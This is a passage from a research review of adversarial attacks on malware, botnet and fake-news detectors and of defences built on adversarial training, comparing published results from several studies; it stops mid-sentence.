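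The detector was a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. It had 100 trees and used 24,222 features of each file. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it on examples made from 1,500 malicious files.

| Hardened on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| MoEvA2 without the rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
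| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only examples from AIMED itself, the realistic attack, helped. At the average speeds, generating 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED, 15 hours with MoEvA2 and 3 seconds with PGD. MoEvA2 therefore takes nearly as long as AIMED, even though its examples didn't help.

PGD needs a gradient, and a random forest has none, so Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network on the same data and attacked that instead. The examples were therefore not aimed at the weak points of the random forest they were meant to harden. This can't fully explain why PGD failed, because MoEvA2 needs no gradient and also failed.

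### Direction, size and features

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks had changed the same original items. If $\delta_u$ is the unrealistic change and $\delta_r$ the realistic one, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{\lVert \delta_u \rVert \, \lVert \delta_r \rVert}$$

The first measure is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The second measure, called aggressiveness, is the size of a change divided by the distance from the original item to the nearest correctly classified item in the class the attacker wants. The last column of the table is the gain in robust accuracy from training on unrealistic examples divided by the gain from training on realistic ones. For text, both gains are measured against TextFooler.

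| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the realistic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweet Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The malware result fits the explanation well. AIMED moved the files much further than PGD did, and in a different direction. PGD altered nearly all the features slightly, and MoEvA2 altered little except the frequencies of byte values, probably because the rules for those were easiest to satisfy. AIMED changed 266 features every time, mostly ones that record which Windows functions a program uses.

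In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. A detector that learned not to rely on this number was protected against both.

The direction and size of the changes do not explain why training on unrealistic examples helped less for text than for botnet traffic. The cosine similarity was higher for the tweets than for Neris, and the sizes matched more closely, yet this training gave a quarter of the benefit on the tweets and all of it on Neris. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the changes in the classifier's last layer. Any change that makes the classifier read a positive review as negative has to move the review towards the negative ones in that layer, so a high similarity is partly to be expected.

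Their better explanation for text is how widely the examples are spread. The misspelled texts lay close together in that layer, while TextFooler's examples were more scattered, with a dispersion score 71.7% higher for positive film reviews. If new examples all fall in a region the classifier has already learned, they teach it nothing about other regions, which would also explain why adding more misspelled texts did not help. With 20 passes through the data instead of 5, and so about four times as many examples, the classifiers still did not become as robust as those trained on TextFooler. Increasing the malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference either.

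### What three tasks can support

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples are worth trying, but that if a small number do not help, no number will. Trying them is sensible, because generating them with PGD takes very little compute. The second conclusion is too strong, because it rests on only two tasks and a fourfold increase in the number of examples.

The tasks also differ in too many ways to show what caused the different results. The text task used a language model and fine-tuning, the botnet task a neural network and continuous adversarial training, and the malware task a random forest and a single round of retraining. The realistic attacks differ even more. FENCE is in effect PGD with rules, while AIMED has nothing in common with PGD. The botnet result therefore shows that training examples can break the rules and still be useful when the real attack searches in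 much the same way. It doesn't show whether they would protect against a criminal who rewrites the botnet's software, and Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack of that kind to test.

### Later work on tabular data

Traffic summaries are tabular data, in which each column holds one feature. Since 2022, examples that obey the rules for such data have come to take less computing time to make. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) developed a gradient method called CAPGD that penalises broken rules and, after every step, recalculates any feature that the others determine. It is 75 times faster than MoEvA2 but finds fewer successful examples, so they combined the two in an attack called CAA, which is up to five times faster than MoEvA2. A method from *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) fooled a classifier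 about as often as PGD and broke the rules roughly ten times less than the next best attack.

Neither CAA nor this newer method guarantees that the feature values it produces correspond to a working program, so both are more useful for traffic records and loan applications than for malware.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test five types of neural network on the same malware data and on a botnet set that matches Neris in size. Without any hardening, all five had a robust accuracy of 93 to 97% on malware, whereas AIMED had got about a quarter of the malware past the random forest. The classifiers differ, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the 2022 explanation that a search among feature vectors finds few of the weak points that AIMED finds, so training a detector on its results helps little.

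The botnet results were less uniform than in 2022. Three of the five networks withstood CAA without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised a fourth network's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0%, but cut the fifth's accuracy on unaltered data from 96.0% to 0.2%. The clearest gains were in detecting phishing web addresses, where robust accuracy ranged from 8.9% to 58.0% before adversarial training and from 56.2% to 91.8% after it.

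Simonetto and colleagues also found that impossible examples are unreliable for testing. Among networks without hardening, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obeyed them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, address this problem with a tool that gives implausible examples less weight in a classifier's robustness score. Restricting an attack to features that can change may also make it look less alarming. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), such attacks lowered the ROC-AUC of a simple credit-scoring model from 90.4% to 86.2%.

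### Later work on malware

Other researchers have confirmed the malware result on different systems. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) attacked Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, by rewriting an app's permission requests in a form it overlooks. Drebin caught 42% of the altered apps. Retraining on two attacks that only change feature vectors raised this to 53% and 55%, and retraining on the real attack raised it to 88%. When a neural network replaced Drebin's simpler classifier, retraining on one of the feature-vector attacks lowered the share caught from 61% to 50%. Each test used only 100 malicious apps, so small differences mean little, but a gap of more than 30 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

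*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studied a component of a commercial antivirus product that classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Attacks on the original model succeeded 73.8% of the time, and gradient-based adversarial training only reduced this to 72.2%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to train an attacker that could make only feasible changes. It could add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, but not remove any. After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, a newly trained attacker allowed up to 1,000 changes never succeeded, and accuracy on clean data had risen from 99.0% to 99.1%. However, the new attacker had the same list of possible changes, so the experiment did not test the model against changes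 outside that list.

This work also shows a way to avoid building and running every altered program, which would have taken about seven years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, and checked on a handful of real programs that such changes were possible. A defender therefore needs only features that working malware could produce, not the malware itself. MoEvA2 was a similar attempt that failed, probably because its rules excluded contradictory files but did not describe what an attacker can do to a file.

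Working examples are also scarcer than the time needed to make one suggests. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that some malicious programs may have no variant that evades a given detector, so a defender with few samples may not get enough training data from them. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that many attacks on Android detectors that researchers had presented as realistic produce apps that cannot be rebuilt or no longer work properly.

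Realism alone is not enough either. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two realistic attacks as training material for seven Android malware detectors. Both attacks insert code fragments from the same set of harmless apps. The first, from Pierazzi and colleagues, always picks the fragment that lowers the detector's score most, so its examples resemble one another. The paper's own attack, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning. Its examples are more varied because they come from the whole learning process, including less polished attempts. REPLICANT still succeeded 62.4% of the time against detectors trained on the first attack. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT's examples, it succeeded 9.9% of the time and the first attack 16.3%. This agrees with the finding on text that widely spread examples protect better. However, training on REPLICANT's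 examples also lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month from 0.80 to 0.75.

The protection also depended on the attacker having no new code fragments. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with half of the fragments, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with the same half and 91.3% of the time with all of them. Detectors also need regular retraining on new apps because both malware and harmless software change, but monthly updates raised a fixed attacker's average success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new attack examples to each update kept the rate at 0.6%.

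*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead builds resistance into the features and the model. It uses monotonic models, in which adding a feature can never make a program look less suspicious. An attacker therefore cannot disguise malware from such a detector by inserting harmless code, however much they add. But the detector also has to ignore signs that a program is harmless, like a spam filter that gives no credit for innocent words.

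## Fake news detectors attacked through single words and reader comments

An altered fake news story has to stay false, but no program can reliably check this the way a sandbox can check that altered malware still runs. Attackers can avoid this problem by leaving the story unchanged and posting comments under it, since many detectors also take comments as input.

### Word-level attacks on false statements

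Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, trained three detectors to tell true statements from false ones, using data from Untrue.News, a search engine for fake stories. Two detectors used the language models BERTweet and RoBERTa, and the third used Flair, which reads each word as a string of characters in its context. They then ran attack programs from TextAttack, an open-source collection, on about 40 false statements to get the detectors to rate them true. They did not harden any of the detectors.

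The table shows how many false statements got past a detector after being altered, counting only those it had caught in their original form. The average covers nine attacks, including the three shown.

| Attack | What it changes | BERTweet | RoBERTa | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces words with near-synonyms | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 91% | 90% | 33% |
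| CheckList | Mainly replaces names, numbers and places | 21% | 8% | 3% |
| Average of nine | | 72% | 68% | 55% |

Near-synonyms got almost every statement past the detectors. Misspellings mostly failed against Flair, probably because a misspelled word still shares most of its characters with the original. Flair was the weakest detector on unaltered statements, with an F1 score of 0.71 against 0.83 for RoBERTa and 0.84 for BERTweet. With so few statements, each one accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

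Koenders and colleagues concede that people would see through many of the altered statements. One of their examples is a report that the Hollywood action star "Christelle Chan" has died. This no longer spreads the original rumour, which was presumably about Jackie Chan, so the attacker gains little even if the detector fails to flag it.

### When an edit changes the truth

Suppose a false report says that a city closed 12 schools, when it really closed 2. If an attacker replaces "closed" with "shut", the claim stays the same, so the label "false" is still correct. Changing 12 to 15 changes the claim, but the report is still false. Changing 12 to 2 makes the report true, so the old label is wrong.

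A program that swaps names and numbers at random will usually leave false reports false, but it will make most true reports false, because almost any other number would be wrong. A defender who trains on the altered reports with their original labels would teach the detector to accept false reports as true.

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, used this to test whether detectors respond when the truth of a text changes. They built their detectors on BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They trained one on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements, and another on the Kaggle Fake-News data, a set of articles from the 2016 US presidential election.

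Their first edit negated sentences, such as by changing "is" to "is not". The second swapped Democrats and Republicans in true texts that they had picked by hand because the swap would make them false. For example, it replaced John Kerry with Sarah Sanders in "John Kerry rejects suggestions of U.S. involvement in Turkey coup". The third removed words such as "totally" from false texts, which should not change the verdict.

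| Edit | Correct response | Verdicts changed, LIAR | Verdicts changed, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated sentences | Change | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swapped politicians | Change | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Removed intensifiers | Keep | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The Kaggle detector gives the clearer result. It was 98.8% accurate on ordinary articles but almost never changed its verdict when sentences were changed to mean the opposite. It therefore can't have been comparing claims with facts, and must have relied on other differences between the real and fake articles, such as vocabulary. The LIAR detector changed its verdict more often, but it was only 57.5% accurate on ordinary text, so some of those changes may be mostly noise.

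The negation test is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because the program missed some of the sentences it was supposed to negate, and reversing some of the verbs in a long false article does not make the whole article true. Even so, the results contrast with those of Koenders and colleagues, whose detectors changed nearly every verdict when synonyms replaced words. Detectors of this general type seem to react to wording when they should react to meaning.

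Flores and Hao did not harden their detectors. Their negated sentences and swapped names do not meet the definition of an attack example, because they change the correct label. A defender could still train on them, but would first have to work out the new label for each one.

### BODEGA: a common test for credibility classifiers

These two studies used different data and different measures, so their results are hard to compare. BODEGA, introduced by Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, is free software that puts attacks and classifiers through the same tests. It also returns every successful attack example with the changes highlighted, so that people can inspect them. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, describe its four tasks:

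- recognising propaganda in single sentences
- checking claims against supplied evidence
- detecting rumours in Twitter threads
- recognising hyperpartisan news articles, meaning extremely one-sided ones

They used it to test attacks written by language models. The attacks targeted models ranging from a small neural network to a version of Google's Gemma with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

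BODEGA scores each altered text on three scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results. The first score is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it did not, so an attack that fails to change the label scores 0 overall. The second measures how similar the altered text is to the original in meaning, using a program called BLEURT, and the third measures how similar their characters are. An attack that changes the label and scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.8 for characters gets 0.72 overall.

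The multiplication penalises attacks that badly damage the text, as some of those used by Koenders and colleagues did. It is less effective against edits that change whether the text is true. Adding "not" to a long sentence leaves nearly all its characters in place, so the attack can still score well unless the reversed meaning lowers its BLEURT score.

The tasks also differ in what makes a label correct. Replacing a loaded word with a neutral one leaves a false claim false, but it may remove what made a sentence propaganda. The same edit can therefore be a valid attack in the fact-checking task but not in the propaganda task.

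BODEGA measures classifiers' robustness but does not improve it. It provided the tests for InCrediblAE, a 2024 shared task in which research teams competed to produce the best attacks on credibility classifiers.

### Why comments matter to detectors and attackers

A false article stays false whatever people write under it, so a defender can generate any number of hostile comments without changing the article's label.

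Detectors use comments because readers often express doubts or emotions that the article gives no hint of. Comments are most useful when there is little other evidence about a new story. One such detector, dEFEND, looks for links between particular sentences in an article and particular comments.

An attacker who did not publish an article cannot change its text, but anyone with an account can usually comment on it. Clumsy comments attract little suspicion because many genuine ones are badly written. The attacker may want to protect a false story or get a true one flagged. In an example from *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), a detector correctly classified an article from *The Guardian* as real, but classified it as fake after the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" was added.

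### MALCOM

MALCOM, which Le and colleagues built, writes comments of this kind. It learns from real comments to produce text that resembles them and fits the article's headline. It also learns which comments push a detector towards the verdict the attacker wants. If the attacker has no access to the real detector, the attacker trains MALCOM against a substitute.

Le and colleagues tested the attack on celebrity news from the fact-checking site GossipCop and on PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours about nine breaking news events. They report that attempts to get the verdict "real" from five detectors succeeded 94% of the time on average, and attempts to get "fake" succeeded 93.5% of the time. With a substitute detector, the attack produced the verdict "real" about 90% of the time.

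The comments had less effect than these figures suggest, because the detectors often gave the desired verdict without them. In the tests with a substitute, the baseline averaged 54% over both collections and all five detectors. Copying a genuine comment from a related real article raised the average to 74%, and MALCOM's generated comments raised it to 89%, so copying alone achieved more than half of MALCOM's gain.

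The main tests also favoured the attacker because the articles had no other comments and the substitute was trained on the same data as the real detectors. In further tests, with full access to the detector and up to 20 existing comments per article, MALCOM kept its success rate at 80% or more by adding 40% as many comments as the article already had, or eight for an article with 20.

### Filters and human moderators

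Le and colleagues tried to keep MALCOM's comments from reaching the detector, but did not harden the detector itself. Their first defence was a filter that removed comments with more than one suspicious spelling and comments that strayed from the article's topic. The filter worked well against older attacks that misspell words, but most of MALCOM's comments got through because they were correctly spelled and on topic. The spelling check also removed about a third of the genuine comments used for comparison.

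They then recruited more than 100 people online to tell MALCOM's comments from human ones. When shown a single comment and asked whether a machine had written it, people were right 61% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. But this result comes from only 46 answers, too few to rule out a moderate ability to spot the comments.

The third defence was a classifier trained to recognise MALCOM's comments by their language. It was 68% accurate, and would remove about 70% of MALCOM's comments and about 30% of the genuine ones. If an article had ten of each, three malicious and seven genuine comments would remain. Le and colleagues estimate that this would limit MALCOM's success to around 80%, a small improvement given the genuine comments lost.

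They also suggested verifying users' identities, removing fake accounts and training detectors on malicious comments, but left all three untested.

### Training on three groups of malicious comments

Five years later, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, did train a detector on such comments. A revised version of the paper renames the system CogniDir and corrects a weakness in the first experiments. Both versions divide malicious comments into three groups, which the revised version illustrates with a true notice from a health bureau reporting no new cases of a respiratory illness:

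- **Fact distortion** invents details. A commenter claims that a hospital actually reported 47 new cases.
- **Logical confusion** draws a false conclusion. If there are no new cases, the advice to wear masks must mean that the data is fake.
- **Emotional manipulation** works through fear. A friend at the hospital supposedly says that officials are hiding deaths.

Large language models write the comments based on the article and its existing comments. Two annotators checked 540 of them and accepted 90.6% as relevant, natural and true to their group. In the first version's tests on an unhardened detector, emotional comments had the highest average attack success rate at 28.3%, followed by comments with faulty logic at 24.1% and distorted facts at 20.6%.

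The detector turns the article and each comment into numbers with BERT and combines them to reach a verdict. During training, Tong and colleagues repeatedly test it on each group of comments and adjust how many comments of each group it sees next. For group $j$, let $a_j$ be the detector's accuracy and $q_j$ the average probability that it gives to the correct label (a geometric mean). The revised version calculates a vulnerability score $s_j$ and a share of the training comments $p_j$:

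$$s_j = -a_j \ln q_j - (1-a_j)\ln(1-q_j), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j+1}{\sum_k (s_k+1)}$$

Suppose the detector is 90% accurate on distorted facts, 80% on faulty logic and 60% on emotional comments, with average probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The scores are then 0.36, 0.53 and 0.69, and the three categories make up 30%, 33% and 37% of the next training round. Adding 1 to every score keeps the shares close together.

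Oddly, the formula also gives the same score to a group on which the detector is 10% accurate, with an average probability of 0.1, as to one on which both figures are 90%. This should seldom matter in practice. In the first version's tests, average accuracy rose during training from 59% to 82% for the weakest group and from 82% to 90% for the strongest.

The method Tong and colleagues call adversarial training is closer to adversarial retraining. The language models' comments are not generated to fool the current detector, as the strict sense used for images requires, and only the mixture of comments changes during training.

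### How much the training helped

The revised version compares CogniDir with GenFEND, an existing detector that uses comments written by language models as additional evidence. Weibo16 and Weibo20 contain Chinese social media posts, and RumourEval-19 contains English ones. The table gives average F1 scores over three runs, weighting real and fake news equally.

| Data | Detector | Original comments | Malicious comments, before hardening | Malicious comments, after hardening |
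|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 0.954 | 0.789 | 0.943 |
| | GenFEND | 0.921 | 0.577 | 0.862 |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 0.934 | 0.729 | 0.947 |
| | GenFEND | 0.889 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 0.823 | 0.549 | 0.810 |
| | GenFEND | 0.662 | 0.457 | 0.603 |

Hardening restored nearly all the performance that CogniDir had lost to the attack, and much of what GenFEND had lost. The scores on original comments appear to come from the detectors before hardening. If so, the table does not show whether hardening made the detectors worse on ordinary comments, as such training usually does.

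General-purpose language models without special training were also easy to mislead. Qwen2.5-32B's score on Weibo16 fell from 0.83 with the original comments to 0.28 with malicious ones. When the model was set to answer without randomness, its score fell less, from 0.81 to 0.50.

On Weibo20, the hardened CogniDir did slightly better with malicious comments than the original detector did with genuine ones. The first version of the paper reported a much larger gain on RumourEval-19, where the F1 score was 0.730 with the original comments, 0.552 under attack and 0.924 after hardening. The same language model wrote the malicious comments for both training and testing, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's style.

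Tong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the revised version and use comments from three language models instead. In their direct comparison, the change lowered the hardened detector's score on RumourEval-19 from 0.924 to 0.812 but made almost no difference on the Weibo data. The correction was useful, but a stricter test would use comments from a model not used in training.

A hardened detector may still have a second shortcut. The language model is instructed to choose a misleading direction, such as making real news look fake. In the published examples, comments on true news cast doubt on it, while a comment on a misleading appeal for help calls the appeal highly credible. If most of the comments follow this pattern, the detector could score well by recognising machine-written comments and treating them as evidence for the opposite of what they say. An attacker who worked this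 out could protect a false story by posting crude machine-written comments that attack it.

The evidence for the adaptive weighting is also weak. When Tong and colleagues removed it in the first version, the F1 score on Weibo16 fell from 0.945 to 0.568. But the same detector scored 0.788 under attack without any hardening, and the pattern is the same on the other two collections. Training on an even mixture of attacks should not make a detector much worse than training on none, so something besides the weighting probably changed too.

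The test comments came from the same process as the training comments. They were misleading in ways that might fool people, whereas MALCOM searches for comments that change a particular detector's prediction. The results therefore do not show how well CogniDir would withstand MALCOM.

### Other defences and manipulated engagement

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, surveyed attacks on misinformation detectors and matched them with defences. They list several defences from 2025 against hostile comments and messages. SINCon, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a rumour detector to represent a discussion in much the same way whether or not someone has injected malicious messages. Shen and colleagues look for signs that someone has manipulated the discussion around a news item, rather than judging whether the news is true. Wu, Zheng and Zeng instruct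 a language model to reason step by step about manipulative narratives, without training a detector.

In 2025, Koren and colleagues studied attacks that reuse real comments. The survey found no defence aimed at such attacks. Looking for machine-written text is useless against them because people wrote the comments. Copying comments reached 74% in the MALCOM paper, which suggests that these attacks deserve more attention.

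Attackers can also manipulate who appears to share a story. Some detectors analyse the network of users and the stories they share, assuming that false stories spread differently from true ones. Several attacks from 2023 and 2024 use bots or other controlled accounts to add shares and interactions that make a fake story look popular or trustworthy. As with comments, the article and its label stay the same. Zeng, Peng and Li responded in 2025 with a detector that treats each link between a user and a story as possibly false. According to Wei and colleagues, this helps against local manipulation but usually fails against long campaigns.

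They found no direct defence against coordinated campaigns or against poisoned data on how stories spread, but their list of gaps is not entirely reliable. It includes the paper by Tong and colleagues only as an attack, in a category marked as having no defence, although most of that paper is about hardening a detector.

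## Fake news rewritten in a different style

A large language model can rewrite a whole false article in seconds and keep its claims, whereas swapping single words or adding comments leaves most of the article unchanged. The rewrite can change how a detector classifies the article, because many detectors have learned to associate sober prose with true articles and lurid prose with false ones. Four defences against such rewrites (SheepDog, AdStyle, AdSent and MANTIS) train a detector on rewritten articles.

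### How detectors come to rely on style

Researchers report near-perfect scores on ISOT, a widely used collection of fake and real news, and Verma (2026) investigated why in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. The real articles in ISOT all come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached an F1 score of 0.994. It still scored 0.981 after Verma removed thousands of duplicates and obvious giveaways, such as the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99% of the real articles. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words still left a score of 0.926, so the classifier must have been picking up house style and subject matter spread across the whole vocabulary. These patterns were of little use on LIAR, the collection of politicians' statements, where Verma's three detectors had ROC-AUCs of 54 to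 57%, only slightly better than guessing.

A detector readily learns such a cue if the training data contains one. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite articles so that, for example, fake news was negative in tone and real news positive in the training data, and the reverse in the test data. BERT's average accuracy over 16 collections fell from 78% to 9%, far worse than guessing, because the detector relied on tone and the tone now matched the wrong label. Fake news written in a sober style misleads a detector trained on sensational fakes in much the same way.

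### SheepDog: imitating a newspaper

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones in the style of two tabloids, the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. Pairing each mainstream outlet with each tabloid gives four attack sets, A to D. In one case, a detector built on RoBERTa flagged an article promoting cannabis oil as a cancer treatment, but classified two rewrites of it as real news.

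In another of their examples, a rewrite in a professional tone changes the headline "BREAKING: Obamas Daughter BUSTED By The Cops For Doing This" to "Malia Obama's Recent Activities Raise Concerns". The story still includes the party, the noise complaints and the Secret Service, but photos of her smoking marijuana become photos "allegedly" showing it. This is a weaker claim, so even a careful rewrite can change the meaning slightly.

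SheepDog, their defence, trains RoBERTa on three versions of each article. Besides the original $p$, there is a rewrite $p_R$ in a tone typical of reliable sources, such as "neutral", and a rewrite $p_F$ in a tone typical of unreliable ones, such as "sensational". Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{news}}(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(p_R, p) + D(p_F, p)\big] + L_{\text{reasons}}$$

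The first term is the ordinary loss on the original article. $D$ measures the difference between the detector's predictions for the original and for a rewrite, so the loss increases when a change of tone changes the prediction. For the last term, GPT-3.5 labels each fake article with faults from a list of four, such as a lack of credible sources, and the detector also learns to predict these labels.

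The table gives F1 scores on the original articles and on attack set A. PolitiFact contains political news, GossipCop contains celebrity news, and LUN contains articles from reliable and unreliable publishers.

| Data | Detector | Original articles | Rewritten articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | RoBERTa | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| | SheepDog | 0.884 | 0.810 |
| GossipCop | RoBERTa | 0.741 | 0.710 |
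| | SheepDog | 0.758 | 0.745 |
| LUN | RoBERTa | 0.821 | 0.525 |
| | SheepDog | 0.930 | 0.856 |

The training rewrites account for nearly all of the gain. SheepDog scored 0.533 on rewritten LUN articles without them and 0.848 without the list of faults. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, so SheepDog could have learned to handle only that model's style. But when Meta's Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites, the score was still 0.819.

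General-purpose language models do worse without training on the task. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on SheepDog's attack sets. Under the strongest attack, every model's accuracy was between 31 and 41% on every collection. On LUN, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 37%, while the three models' confidence in their answers stayed near 95%. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss most of these errors.

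### AdStyle: searching for new instructions

SheepDog uses the same four tones throughout training, and nothing in the method looks for rewrites that actually fool the detector. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, worried that a detector would memorise such a fixed set. Their method, AdStyle, has a language model search for new instructions in ten rounds of four steps each:

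1. GPT-3.5 receives earlier instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones.
2. The program applies each instruction to 30 training articles and measures the detector's ROC-AUC on the results. The score is the distance from 50%, so a low score means that the detector is close to guessing.
3. The program selects three instructions that confuse the detector, keep the meaning according to GPT-3.5, and change the text in different directions.
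4. GPT-3.5 rewrites the whole training set with these three instructions, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites.

AdStyle attacks the current detector in every round, so it is the closest of the four defences to adversarial training in the strict sense. The rewriting instructions soon became strange, and one from the second round specified "a haunting and macabre tone with a sense of impending horror and madness". Although a forger would not want such an article, training on these rewrites also helped against imitations of CNN. This agrees with the earlier results on text and malware, where more varied examples gave better protection.

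On PolitiFact, an ordinary detector had an average ROC-AUC of 85.5% across four publisher styles, compared with 90.1% for SheepDog and 94.0% for AdStyle. The scores were closer on GossipCop, at 84.5%, 86.7% and 87.2%. AdStyle helped most when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact data, it scored 78.3%, compared with 65.3% for SheepDog. It still scored higher when Google's Gemini-Pro wrote the attacks, with 91.2% against 89.0%.

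Feedback from earlier rounds made the biggest difference. When GPT-3.5 proposed instructions without seeing past scores, ROC-AUC against the CNN style fell from 91.7% to 82.0%, barely above the ordinary detector's 81.3%. Choosing three of the 30 proposals at random lowered ROC-AUC by only one percentage point.

These tests seem to have been milder than SheepDog's. Park and colleagues report results for one publisher at a time, which suggests that they rewrote real and fake articles in the same style. That would remove style as a cue, whereas SheepDog's attack reverses the cue. AdStyle's search also ranks instructions that reduce the detector to guessing above those that make it worse than guessing, on the grounds that the latter damage the content. The results therefore don't show how well AdStyle would resist an attacker who reverses the styles.

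### AdSent: neutral articles look true

An attacker can also keep the publisher's style and change only the emotional tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) told a language model to make real news negative and fake news positive without changing any facts. On PolitiFact, RoBERTa's F1 score fell from 0.813 to 0.598. The score of SheepDog, which is trained on changes of style, fell from 0.899 to 0.784, so that training gave only partial protection against changes of tone.

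A neutral tone disguised fake news much better than a positive one, which they had expected to work best because earlier work had linked it to true news. The table shows how rewriting changed Llama-3.1-8B's classifications of GossipCop articles that it had originally classified correctly. The model had no training on the task.

| New tone | Fake articles no longer caught, of 267 | Real articles newly flagged, of 633 |
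|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 128 | 81 |
| Positive | 26 | 260 |
| Negative | 34 | 299 |

This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who found that sober rewrites did little harm and sensational ones did a great deal. But they measured overall accuracy and confidence, which don't distinguish missing a fake article from flagging a real one. In the table's data, overall accuracy was about 52% after both neutral and positive rewriting, although neutral rewriting made the classifier miss five times as many fake articles, the only error a forger cares about.

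The defence, AdSent, removes tone as a cue. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and Llama-3.1-8B learns to classify the rewritten versions. In use, the system rewrites each new article in the same way before classifying it. The defender doesn't have to guess which tone an attacker will choose, but has to rewrite every article.

On neutralised articles, AdSent's F1 score was 0.878 on PolitiFact and 0.783 on GossipCop, compared with 0.830 and 0.396 for SheepDog. On GossipCop, SheepDog flagged 93% of the neutralised real articles as fake, the opposite of Llama's error, so a neutral tone does not make every detector more likely to classify articles as real.

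An expert compared 30 rewrites with their originals and found that all ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only 70% of the negative ones did. The rest failed mostly because the model had altered quotations to fit the tone.

### MANTIS: the hardest of six rewrites

Different articles are vulnerable to different rewrites. *MANTIS* (2026) tested this on GossipCop with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Of the articles the model first classified correctly, it misclassified 41 only after a change of writing style, 42 only after a change of emotion, and 82 only after a change of framing, meaning how an article is presented to people who might share it. The paper's defence, also called MANTIS, therefore chooses a rewrite for each article separately.

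Before training starts, GPT-5-mini rewrites every article six times:

- **Style:** as a mainstream newspaper or as a tabloid.
- **Emotion:** in neutral language or with stronger feeling.
- **Framing:** as useful public information or as a bid for attention and shares.

The instructions tell the model to change only one of these at a time, to keep names, numbers and expressions of doubt, and to copy direct quotations word for word. They do not reveal whether the article is real or fake.

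Whenever an article $x$ with label $y$ comes up in training, the current detector classifies all six rewrites, which form the set $V$. The program picks the one with the highest loss:

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \big[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid v)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid v)$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. The detector then learns from the original and the selected rewrite together:

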